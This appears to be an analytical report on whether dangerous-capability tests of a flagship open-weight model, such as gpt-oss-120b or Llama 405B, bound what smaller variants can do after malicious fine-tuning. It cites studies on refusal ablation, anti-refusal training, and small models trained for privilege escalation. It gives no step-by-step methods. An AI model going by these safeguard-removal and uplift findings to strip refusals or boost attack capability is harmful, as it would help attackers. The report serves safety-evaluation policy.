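Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but they test knowledge related to dangerous uses of these fields. The researchers took the answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so refusals couldn't lower its accuracy. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer, measured on a separate set of questions. A model with 80 percent accuracy and 50 percent compliance would score 0.40.

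The table gives the biology results. The last three columns show accuracy multiplied by compliance, using the figures Dombrowski and colleagues published for each version of the model. The fine-tuning column uses the figures for their harmful training set.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Effective capability as released | After fine-tuning | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
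| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 0.03 | 0.68 | No result |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | No result |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

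The released models' scores don't follow their size, because the scores mostly reflect how often each model refuses. Once the refusals are gone, scores rise with size, except that the largest Qwen model scores 0.01 below the next largest after fine-tuning. Accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity also rises with size in both families.

Fine-tuning also did more damage to the small models. Dombrowski and colleagues had another AI model judge the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions before and after fine-tuning on harmful requests. The smallest Llama model's score fell from 80 to 58 percent, while the largest model's fell from 97 to 92 percent. An attacker who removes refusals this way therefore loses more answer quality with a small model, although refusal ablation largely avoids this damage.

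The results for Llama 405B show how much the upper-bound argument depends on thorough elicitation. The researchers could not run the toolkit's removal methods on a model this large with their eight processors. They wrote separate code to fine-tune it but failed to produce a good version with refusal ablation. Their best score for the 405B model was 0.68, while the 8B model reached 0.73 and the 70B model 0.81 after refusal ablation. An evaluator who tested only the 405B model and took 0.68 as the upper limit for the family would have set the limit too low.

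The 405B model had the highest accuracy in the family but still refused about a fifth of the dangerous requests. With a better method, it would probably have ranked first again. A flagship's size can make it the hardest model to elicit fully, particularly for an evaluator with limited hardware. This matters less for gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI had far more computing power and brought refusals close to zero.

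The study supports the ordering premise only for anti-refusal training. It included no domain training to make the models better at biology or cybersecurity, and their accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of where it started. If fine-tuning leaves accuracy unchanged, the model that scored highest before will still score highest afterwards. The evidence on whether a small model can catch up when trained in new skills comes from other experiments.

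The measure is also fairly crude. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that it may overestimate danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. Multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model can carry out a long task, such as breaking into a computer network. The researchers also acknowledge that two families are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Developers that rely on the argument

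Meta made the argument explicitly in September 2024, when it released the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. It had already tested whether the larger Llama 3.1 70B and 405B models could help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, and it "determined that such testing also applies to the smaller 1B and 3B models". For cyberattacks, Meta relied on two studies of the 405B model alone. One measured whether the model made people better or faster at hacking, and the other tested whether it could carry out ransomware attacks by itself. Meta "broadly" believed that these results also applied to the new models because they were smaller and less capable.

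Meta had two advantages that OpenAI lacks with gpt-oss-20b. First, Llama 3.1 405B has more than 120 times as many parameters as the 3B model, whereas gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many as gpt-oss-20b. Second, Meta made the small models by cutting down larger ones and training the result partly to reproduce the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Models made this way are likely to be weaker versions of the originals, at least before anyone fine-tunes them.

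But Meta does not report fine-tuning the larger models for these tests to increase their dangerous capabilities. In the notation above, Meta measured something close to C(flagship, 0), but the argument requires C(flagship, B). Given the size of the gap, a fine-tuned 3B model was unlikely to catch up with an unmodified 405B model, but Meta's tests did not rule it out.

Google has used the same reasoning for closed models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of these levels. Gemini 3 Flash is less capable than Pro, so Google DeepMind concluded in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro".

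Google took more care in July 2026, when it released another small closed model that scored much higher than its predecessor on coding and computer tasks. On one test of work in a terminal, the score rose from 31 to 54 percent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) again relies on the evaluation of a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but adds that the company's assessments found no material gain over the larger model in the areas its framework covers. The company does not publish the scores behind this finding. Such a check gives direct evidence about which model is more capable as released, and it takes much less work than a full evaluation.

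The inference from the largest model to the smaller ones is safer for closed models, because Google can withdraw a model if the inference is wrong. With an open-weight model, the ordering has to hold for every modified version that anyone can afford to make.

Google's practice for its own open-weight models is less clear. It tested all five sizes of Gemma 4, without safety filters, for content that breaks its policies, such as hate speech, harassment and instructions for dangerous activities. It found few violations at any size. But the technical report gives no results for dangerous capability in biology or cybersecurity, and it doesn't mention fine-tuning the models before the safety tests. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists the same categories of harmful content.

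Google states in both documents that Gemma 4 goes through the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini. Those may include tests for dangerous capabilities, but Google does not specify which tests it ran on which sizes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it tested only the 31B model, tested all five, or relied on results from Gemini. Google published results for the released versions of every size, but none for versions fine-tuned to be dangerous. OpenAI did publish such results, though for only one size.

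### Scarce experts and computing power

A developer could accept that the ordering premise is uncertain and still test only the flagship, because malicious fine-tuning needs people who understand both AI training and a dangerous field, and few do. Wallace and colleagues write that specialists have to select the data for such capabilities carefully. They also say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model they used for comparison. The limit of 14 business days on METR's recommendations suggests that time was also short.

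Testing every size in a family takes much more work than testing only the largest. Training each of Gemma 4's five sizes separately for biology and cybersecurity would take ten runs instead of two. The best settings may differ between sizes, so each run may need its own adjustments. Evaluating the trained models also takes time. OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each of more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, which is over 1,600 attempts per version.

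If larger models in a family are generally more capable, the best use of limited time is to test the flagship more thoroughly. An extra week on gpt-oss-120b makes the estimated upper limit more reliable for both models, while a week on gpt-oss-20b yields information only about that model. Splitting the time evenly across a family could leave every model's capabilities poorly elicited, including those of the model most likely to reach the threshold.

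Many developers had not published a test of even one model by 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at public documents that year and found no sign that leading developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing them with safeguards removed. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. A rule requiring a full test of every size might lead some developers to run several superficial tests or release fewer small models.

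But testing only the largest model saves less for the two gpt-oss models than for a family of five. Much of the expense went into preparation that OpenAI would not have had to repeat for gpt-oss-20b. It had already gathered the training material, built the tests and recruited scientists for the human baselines. For TroubleshootingBench alone, experts had submitted more than 100 laboratory protocols. The smaller model would still have needed its own training runs, analysis and hands-on testing by SecureBio. But anti-refusal training took only mild tuning on gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI could at least have repeated that step on gpt-oss-20b and run the existing biology tests on the result.

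## The case that small variants need their own fine-tuning test

The view that gpt-oss-20b needed its own malicious fine-tuning test rests on two different worries, which are easy to confuse because both arise from small models being cheap to train.

The *ceiling claim* is that someone could fine-tune the small variant past the level the evaluator measured on the flagship. The *access claim* is that the small variant could reach a lower level that is still harmful, and that many more attackers could afford to get it there. Suppose OpenAI's test had taken gpt-oss-120b to 45 on an invented scale of danger. Under the ceiling claim, gpt-oss-20b could reach 50. Under the access claim, it might never pass 40, but 40 would be enough to do harm and thousands more people could get it there.

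### Which premise each claim contradicts

The argument that the flagship's score is an upper bound for smaller variants assumes that the evaluator thoroughly elicited the flagship's capabilities, that a small variant can't overtake the flagship, and that a model below the threshold adds little harm. The claim that a small variant can beat the flagship's measured score contradicts the second assumption only if that score is close to the flagship's best. If the evaluator underestimated the flagship, a small variant could beat the score and still be the weaker model. That result would show a failure of elicitation and wouldn't disprove the second assumption.

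The access claim is compatible with both of those premises. It contradicts the threshold premise, because the harm from a model depends on how many people misuse it as well as on how much it helps each of them:

expected extra incidents = number of attackers × added chance that each succeeds

Suppose 100 people could afford to modify the flagship, which would raise each person's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Another 1,000 could afford to modify only the small variant, which would raise each person's chance by 1 point. With these invented numbers, the flagship would lead to 2 extra incidents on average and the small variant to 10, even though the small variant is weaker and may be far below the threshold.

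The claims also need different evidence. The access claim needs an estimate of how many people could use each model and what they could do with it. The ceiling claim needs an experiment that compares two models trained equally hard in the same field. According to a commentary on terrorist misuse from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, a small, specialised model "routinely beats a large, general-purpose one" in a narrow field, at a fraction of the cost. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b could beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI had specialised the larger model too. It is more of a problem for Meta, which reported no such training of the large Llama models whose results it applied to the small ones.

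### Why the stronger model can depend on the budget

Each round of training costs less on a small model, so the same money buys more rounds. A small variant can therefore be the better choice for an attacker with a modest budget even if the flagship wins when money is plentiful. Two curves with invented numbers show how. Let n be the number of training rounds the attacker pays for, and let the scores be:

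small variant: 25 + 20 × n / (n + 10)

flagship: 30 + 25 × n / (n + 10)

The flagship starts 5 points higher than the small variant and can gain up to 25 points, while the small variant can gain up to 20. Both make half their possible gain in the first 10 rounds, and later rounds add less and less. The small variant's only advantage is that each round costs $1,000 instead of $10,000.

| Budget (invented) | Rounds on small variant | Small variant's score | Rounds on flagship | Flagship's score |
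|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 35.0 | 1 | 32.3 |
| $50,000 | 50 | 41.7 | 5 | 38.3 |
| $100,000 | 100 | 43.2 | 10 | 42.5 |
| $1,000,000 | 1,000 | 44.8 | 100 | 52.7 |

The small variant scores higher than the flagship at budgets between about $4,300 and $116,000, and the flagship scores higher at all others. The small variant doesn't score above 45 at any budget. An evaluator who spent $1 million on the flagship and measured 52.7 would therefore have a valid upper limit for both models, and could clear both if the threshold were 60.

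The ceiling claim is false in this example, but the access claim may be true. If a score of 40 is enough to do some harm, an attacker needs about $67,000 to reach it with the flagship but only $30,000 with the small variant. For the ceiling claim to be true as well, the small variant would have to gain more from training. If it could gain 40 points instead of 20, it would reach 64.6 for $1 million, which is over the threshold, and testing the flagship would not have revealed this.

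The example also shows why the choice of attacker matters. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test of dangerous capability unless the evaluator specifies the attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, time and money. Money has five tiers, from under $1,000 to over $10 million. OpenAI specified an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which falls in the $1 million to $10 million tier. In the example, the small variant leads only at budgets between $1,000 and $1 million, where OpenAI ran no test.

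Curves like these sometimes cross in practice. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on mathematics problems, at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. With equal computing power, the 32-billion-parameter model at first performed better than the 72-billion-parameter model because it completed more training steps, but the larger model later overtook it.

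But this was an exception. When the smaller sizes were compared with each other, the larger model led from the start. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports an even clearer result, in which a large mixture-of-experts model beat an 8-billion-parameter model while using one sixth of the training compute, and its estimated maximum performance was much higher. So the extra training steps a small model gets from the same compute don't guarantee it a lead at any budget.

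The small variant has even less of an advantage if the attacker is short of training material instead of money. When Tan and colleagues gave every size the same number of problems, the larger models learned more from them. In biology, where good training material has to be written by experts, a shortage of it may matter more than the price of computing. The problems were mathematical, though, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to dangerous skills.

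The example probably overstates the price difference for the gpt-oss models, at least for compute. Training cost depends heavily on active parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has only 1.4 times as many as gpt-oss-20b. If a round on the flagship cost $1,400 instead of $10,000, the small variant in the example would never outperform the flagship. A larger cost advantage for the small model would have to come from something other than compute, mainly the cheaper hardware that can hold it in memory.

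An attacker also has to decide how to divide the training budget. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) held the total roughly fixed and varied the shares spent on generating attempts, updating the model and grading the answers. The best division depended on the model's size and the measure of success, so an evaluator who reuses the flagship's settings on a small variant may underestimate what the variant can do after fine-tuning. If a separate AI model grades the answers, grading each one costs about the same whatever the size of the model being trained, which reduces the saving from choosing a small one.

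### What follows from the flagship's result

If the flagship stays below the threshold after thorough MFT and the ordering premise holds, the small variant is below it too. The access claim then matters only for harm that the threshold was not meant to capture, which for OpenAI's High threshold includes most fraud and cyberattacks on small organisations. Repeating the High assessment on gpt-oss-20b would not show how serious that harm is. OpenAI would have to choose a lower level of capability that worries it, then estimate how many people could reach that level with each model.

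The access claim is also weaker if attackers can share their work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is guidance from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. It distinguishes four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users who can't modify a model to groups with resources comparable to a developer's, and notes that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If such a team did this with the flagship, it would pay the $67,000 in the example once, and other attackers would pay only to run the model. The small variant would still be cheaper to run, but its lower training cost would matter much less.

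Testing only the largest model assumes that no smaller variant is more dangerous after malicious fine-tuning, and the largest model's result can't show whether that is true. Unless the largest model scores far below the risk threshold, a small variant that scores modestly higher could cross it, and only a test of that variant would reveal this before release.

If the flagship crosses the threshold, its score is still an upper limit for the small variant, but it no longer shows that the small variant is below the threshold. In the example, if the threshold were 50, the flagship would exceed it at 52.7, while the small variant could never score above 45. The developer could safely release the small variant but would have no evidence for doing so until it ran a separate test. That test could benefit the developer by supporting a release that would otherwise be hard to justify.

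Small variants also need their own test if the developer withholds the flagship for some other reason and never runs a malicious fine-tuning test on it, because there is then no flagship result to apply to them. Developers have begun to hold back weights, at least for a time. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before its developer published the weights. A developer that keeps its largest model closed for longer may still want to publish the smaller ones, and this will become more common as flagships approach High capability.

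Finally, the evaluator may have failed to elicit the flagship's full capabilities. FAR.AI's researchers, for example, could not fully remove the refusals of Llama 3.1 405B. A low score then does not show that either model is safe. More work on the flagship could show that both are, while a thorough test of the small variant could show this only for that variant.

Testing the small variant can still help expose the mistake. If it scores higher than the flagship on a task where size normally helps, the evaluator has good reason to re-examine the flagship. Evaluators can also use less compute by trying many training methods on the small model before using the best ones on the flagship. But if the small variant scores lower, as expected, that does not confirm that the flagship's test was thorough.

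### What OpenAI concedes

In their list of limitations, Wallace and colleagues concede that models could differ in ways other than their test scores. They name ease of fine-tuning, ease of inference (running the model) and how often a model hallucinates, or makes up false information.

The first two factors probably favour gpt-oss-20b and support the access claim, but hallucination favours the flagship, gpt-oss-120b. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly 91 percent of the time without a web browser, compared with 78 percent for gpt-oss-120b. On questions about people, the figures were 53 and 49 percent. A novice who can't recognise a false answer would be worse off with the smaller model, although a browser would reduce the problem. It is therefore unclear which model these factors make more dangerous overall, and OpenAI did not try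 to measure their combined effect.

Wallace and colleagues' other concession is a forecast that even small open-weight models may reach the High threshold. This is consistent with the claim that the largest model's result is a ceiling for the smaller ones. But if the forecast is right, developers will eventually have small models from families whose largest model is already over the threshold, and testing the largest model can't then show that the small ones are below it. Wallace and colleagues respond by calling for ways to stop people from tuning models towards certain tasks and for investment in making society more resilient, but they do not propose testing each size.

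A general principle in the OpenAI model card comes closer to requiring a separate fine-tuning test for small variants. In earlier comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quoted in the card, OpenAI wrote that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". gpt-oss-20b is also an open-weight release, but OpenAI reports no dangerous-capability test of any modified version of it. This omission is consistent with the principle only if the flagship's result also covers the smaller model.

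### Who argues for testing every size

Few, if any, researchers or institutions have publicly called for malicious fine-tuning tests on every size in a model family, but several have made recommendations that support part of the case.

Tse and colleagues come closest to making this case. They consider worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release, and they want developers to assess a range of possible variants instead of a single system. They also recommend new tests after any material change in a model's training data, training methods or architecture. gpt-oss-20b has fewer layers and experts than gpt-oss-120b and came from a separate training run, so the same reasoning arguably applies to it.

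However, by variants they mean versions that other people make from a released model, and their advice on new tests seems aimed at successive versions of one model. They also recommend only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, so many small variants would receive less testing than their flagships. There is some evidence for giving larger models priority. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards added more dangerous capability to larger models than to smaller ones in both families they studied.

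*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues against treating all open-weight models alike. Some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times larger than others, and the article concludes that models with such different capabilities and risks should not be evaluated as a single category. This supports taking size into account. But the article also treats size as a rough guide to capability, so a developer could equally cite it as a reason to focus on the largest model.

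One developer has shown that running the same safety tests on a whole model family is practical. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, answered the same 88 sets of safety tasks, and another AI model graded more than 16,000 answers from each of the six. But these tests measure how the models behave as released, not what they can do after malicious fine-tuning.

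## Can a specialised small model overtake a larger one?

For gpt-oss-20b to pass the level OpenAI measured on gpt-oss-120b, domain training would have to improve it by more than the initial gap between the two models plus the gain from training the larger one. Both amounts depend on the skill. Before domain training, the two models are almost equal at repairing software but far apart in medicine. Training has greatly improved some small models on narrow security tasks, but it barely improved gpt-oss-120b.

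### Where the two gpt-oss models start

OpenAI tested the released versions of both models at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model works on a problem before answering. The table shows each model's score at high effort, in percent, and the larger model's lead at low and high effort, in percentage points.

| Test | What it involves | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Lead at low effort | Lead at high effort |
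|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | Competition mathematics | 98.7 | 97.9 | 15.4 | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 60.7 | 62.4 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, without tools | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 80.1 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | Serving customers by calling software functions | 54.8 | 67.8 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| HealthBench | Realistic health conversations | 42.5 | 57.6 | 12.6 | 15.1 |

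At low effort, gpt-oss-120b leads by 10 to 15 points on all five tests. With more reasoning, its lead disappears in mathematics and nearly disappears in software repair, but it hardly changes in science and grows in health. The mathematics lead disappears partly because the test has become too easy, with neither model able to score much above 98 percent, whereas the software repair test has no such limit. On Aider Polyglot, another coding test, however, the lead grows from 7 points to 10.

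The gap is also wide, relative to the scores, on plain recall. Without a browser, gpt-oss-20b correctly answers 6.7 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and gpt-oss-120b 16.8 percent. Similarly, on a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, the larger model leads by 4 to 5 points in French and Spanish but by about 12 in Swahili and Yoruba, which probably made up much less of the training text.

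Knowledge depends on size because a model has to store each fact in its weights. Knowing the melting point of one compound rarely helps with the next, so every fact needs its own room, and a model short of room tends to lose the facts that appeared least often in training. A method of reasoning takes up less room relative to how often it is used, because one way of checking a calculation works for thousands of problems. A model can also write out its reasoning, which breaks a hard step into several easier ones. For example, gpt-oss-20b uses more than 20,000 tokens on an average AIME problem. Extra reasoning takes time, and it can't recover a date or a dosage that the weights don't contain. This fits the design of the two gpt-oss models, which differ much more in how many parameters they store than in how much they calculate for each token.

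Cybersecurity draws on both knowledge and reasoning. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, both as released, on ten security tests, mostly multiple-choice questions and exercises in classifying known vulnerabilities. The larger model scored higher on nine of them. It led by 1 point on a general security exam and by 14 points on matching recent vulnerabilities to the type of programming weakness behind them.

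Even before any fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not lead gpt-oss-20b on every test. On the tenth test, in which a model must identify attackers' techniques from written descriptions, gpt-oss-20b scored 48 out of 100 and gpt-oss-120b scored 28. The test has only 60 items, and GPT-5 also scored well below the older GPT-4.1 on it, so it may measure something other than skill.

### What a browser can replace

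A model with tools can look up facts it lacks, and tools help the smaller model more than the larger one. On GPQA Diamond, tools cut the larger model's lead from 8.6 points to 6.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, they cut it from 4.0 points to 1.7. The model card doesn't separate the effect of the browser from that of the tool for running code.

A browser gives a model access only to published information. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished laboratory protocols, gpt-oss-120b scored below the experts even with a browser and extra biology training.

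The model also has to search for the right things and recognise them. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested whether language models could gain full control of a test computer from an ordinary user account. In one scenario, every model found the program that could have given it full control, but then spent its time on other programs that could not.

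Probst and colleagues also let the models draw on reference material about such weaknesses. When they put the raw passages into the prompt that produced the next command, the models more often tried to use tools that the test computer didn't have. The material was more useful when a separate analysis step first compared it with what the model had just seen. For Llama 3.1 8B, the analysis step helped more than the material did. With hints and the analysis step, the model succeeded in 6 of 12 scenarios, and adding the material raised this to 7.

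### A small model trained for one kind of attack

The clearest case of a small model beating larger ones is in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), which used the same 12 scenarios as Probst and colleagues. Each scenario contains one planted weakness, and the task is privilege escalation, which means turning limited access to a computer into full control. A program can check whether the model succeeded.

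Normann and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, first on successful attempts by a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then by reinforcement learning. The computers it practised on had ten of the kinds of weakness found in the test, but none of the same passwords, programs or file locations. The researchers left one kind of weakness out of training entirely. It involves Docker, a system for running software in isolated containers.

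Every model attempted each scenario ten times. The table shows how many of the 120 runs succeeded within 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model and the commands it issues.

| Model | Training for this task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | First stage | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Both stages | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 80.8% |
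| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 100% |

After training, the 4B model outperformed a general model nearly eight times its size. It also beat Claude Opus 4.7, 78.3 percent to 66.7 percent, when the researchers counted only the first five rounds. They estimate that the final training runs cost $121 in rented computing, not counting earlier experiments or the collection of examples.

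But they didn't give any larger model the same training. The study therefore shows that specialisation can outweigh size, but not that a trained small model can beat a trained large one, which is the comparison that matters for the ceiling claim. The small model also didn't overtake the larger model it had learned from.

The trained 4B model led Gemma 4 31B partly because it needed fewer rounds. When Normann and colleagues repeated the comparison with 240 runs per model, the 4B model led by 90.0 percent to 80.4 after 20 rounds, but only by 90.0 to 89.2 after 60. An attacker willing to run 60 rounds would therefore have gained little by using the specialised model instead of Gemma. The researchers had also compressed Gemma to fit on a consumer graphics card, which may have weakened it.

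Within 20 rounds, the trained small model succeeded in all 110 runs on 11 of the 12 scenarios, compared with 87 for Gemma. On the remaining scenario, which involved Docker and was withheld from its training, the small model succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs, while Gemma succeeded every time without special training. Normann and colleagues suggest that training helped little with Docker because the small model knew too little about it to begin with, and reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model already has.

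The trained 4B model also scored close to the benchmark's maximum. A trained Gemma could have beaten it by at most 6.7 points, so measuring how much size still matters after equal training would require a harder test.

### Giving two sizes the same help

Probst and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, although they improved the software around the models and did not change the weights. They added five aids, including the analysis step and the reference material, and in some runs a one-line hint about where the weakness might be. The table shows the share of the 12 scenarios that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

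| Model | Basic software | With hints | With the aids | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

With both the aids and the hints, two small models matched GPT-4o's score with hints alone. Probst and colleagues conclude that small models had done badly because of poor supporting software rather than an inherent limit on their capacity. This seems partly right, but the same help also raised Llama 3.1 70B from 17 percent to 83 percent. The 70B model stayed ahead of the 8B model in its family in all four conditions. With both kinds of help, the score was ten scenarios to eight, which is too few scenarios to measure the gap precisely.

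A specialised model isn't always better. WhiteRabbitNeo, which its developer had fine-tuned on cybersecurity, solved fewer scenarios with full help than the two general models of about the same size. It often timed out, which may account for some of the difference.

The best evidence from training itself comes from *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same cybersecurity training. They tested both on 13 sets of questions and exercises about vulnerabilities, threats and flawed code. They didn't expect the final round of training, which was general, to add security skill.

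| Score | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Average, original Qwen3 model | 48.6 | 54.6 |
| Average after security training | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Average after final general training | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Identifying attack techniques, original model | 9.4 | 26.0 |
| Identifying attack techniques after security training | 60.2 | 52.8 |
| Identifying attack techniques after final general training | 57.3 | 55.2 |

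Comparing the specialised small model only with large models without the same training would have been misleading here. The trained 8B model beat the original 32B model by almost 8 points and the original Qwen3 235B by 4, but it was half a point behind the 32B model that had the same training.

On average, the larger model stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 6 points to about 1. After security training, the 8B model was ahead on 5 of the 13 tests. After the final stage, it still led on identifying attack techniques, where it had started well behind.

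This matters for OpenAI's test because its conclusion that gpt-oss-120b is below the High threshold in biology depends largely on one skill, finding faults in laboratory procedures. A smaller model could be weaker than gpt-oss-120b on average and still overtake it on that skill.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Ovadia and colleagues trained the 8B model from a version that had only been through pre-training. No such version of the 32B model was publicly available, so they started from one that Alibaba had already turned into an assistant. The two models may have responded differently because of their starting points rather than their size. The tests also measured knowledge and short analysis, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. They did not cover tool use or long tasks, where a larger model may keep more of its lead.

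Yang and colleagues' own specialised 8-billion-parameter model beat gpt-oss-120b, which had not been given specialised training, on three of the ten security tests. Two of those three involve matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness. It lost on the other seven, including all four tests of broad security knowledge. Training helped it most on a well-defined exercise that it could practise directly.

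A study of network defence suggests that a model's rank after training can depend on much more than its size. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to place decoys in a changing computer network. The best was a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came fourth. The models came from different developers, so the result is weak evidence about how two sizes in the same family would compare.

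Sayed and colleagues also found that a standard measure of training progress ranked the six models in nearly the reverse order of their performance. With so few models, this could be chance. But an evaluator who uses such a measure to choose the best version of a flagship may choose the wrong one and score the flagship too low.

### Why training moved gpt-oss-120b so little

Normann and colleagues more than doubled their small model's success rate, whereas OpenAI's cybersecurity training improved gpt-oss-120b by so little that the gain may have been due to chance. OpenAI had far more money and computing power, so a lack of resources cannot explain its smaller gain.

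Part of the difference in results comes from where the models started. Before training, Qwen3 4B failed most of its runs and its teacher almost never failed, so it had a lot to learn by imitation. Imitation was the first stage of training and produced 38 of the 53 points it gained. gpt-oss-120b probably had less to learn this way, because OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks. Wallace and colleagues got no improvement from training it on another model's successful solutions.

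OpenAI also set a broader and harder task. Normann and colleagues trained the 4B model for one activity and tested it mainly on kinds of weakness it had practised on. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on challenges from many fields, such as cryptography and web applications, and tested it on harder ones, so its skills had to carry over. The nearest equivalent for the 4B model was the Docker scenario, where training also achieved little.

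More computing power alone would not have removed these limits. Normann and colleagues tried four versions of their reinforcement learning. In each, the model's success on unfamiliar practice computers peaked within the first 400 of 1,000 training steps and then fell, because the model was fitting too closely to the examples it had. An attacker with a large budget would therefore need more varied practice material as well as more training.

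gpt-oss-20b would probably respond more like gpt-oss-120b than like Qwen3 4B, because OpenAI post-trained both gpt-oss models in the same way. Most of the larger model's failures in cybersecurity reflected general weaknesses in using tools and finishing long tasks. On the Tau-Bench tests of using software functions, gpt-oss-20b trails by 11 to 13 points, so it may have somewhat more room to improve. But it would have to make up that ground before it could overtake anything.

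A small model could more plausibly overtake a larger one on a single narrow skill. OpenAI spread its training across many kinds of challenge. Someone who trained gpt-oss-20b on only one kind, with plenty of automatically checked practice, might well beat OpenAI's version of gpt-oss-120b on it. Beating the larger model on one skill would not be enough to bring the smaller one to OpenAI's High threshold, which requires a model to remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks.

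Several narrowly specialised adapters might achieve more together than one alone. Normann and colleagues point out that adapters, the small sets of added weights they trained, can share one copy of a base model, so each new task needs little extra memory. They did not test such a combination. The same approach would also work with the flagship, and someone would still have to train the model, or write software, to select when to use each adapter.

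### Biology

None of these experiments trained two sizes of model on biology, so the evidence there is indirect. The released gpt-oss-20b scores about 9 points below gpt-oss-120b on graduate-level science and 15 points below on health conversations. These gaps are wider than in cybersecurity, and extra reasoning doesn't close either one. In FAR.AI's tests of the Llama and Qwen families, accuracy on biology questions also rose with model size.

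Biology also has fewer of the automatically checked training tasks that worked so well for privilege escalation. A program can confirm within seconds that a model has taken control of a computer, but only laboratory work can confirm that a biological procedure succeeds. Trainers therefore have to rely on questions with known answers, which specialists must write or check. OpenAI had such material, but training on it helped gpt-oss-120b less than removing refusals and adding a browser did.

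A small model might still catch up with a larger one in a single subject, because size may limit the breadth of a model's knowledge much more than its depth. What a small model knows depends on what its developer trained it on as well as how much it can hold. gpt-oss-20b has to store something about history, law, cooking and thousands of other subjects. Someone who cares only about one branch of biology could train it on that branch and let its other knowledge decay. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, an 8B model almost caught up with a 32B model on questions about a technical field after both had been trained on it.

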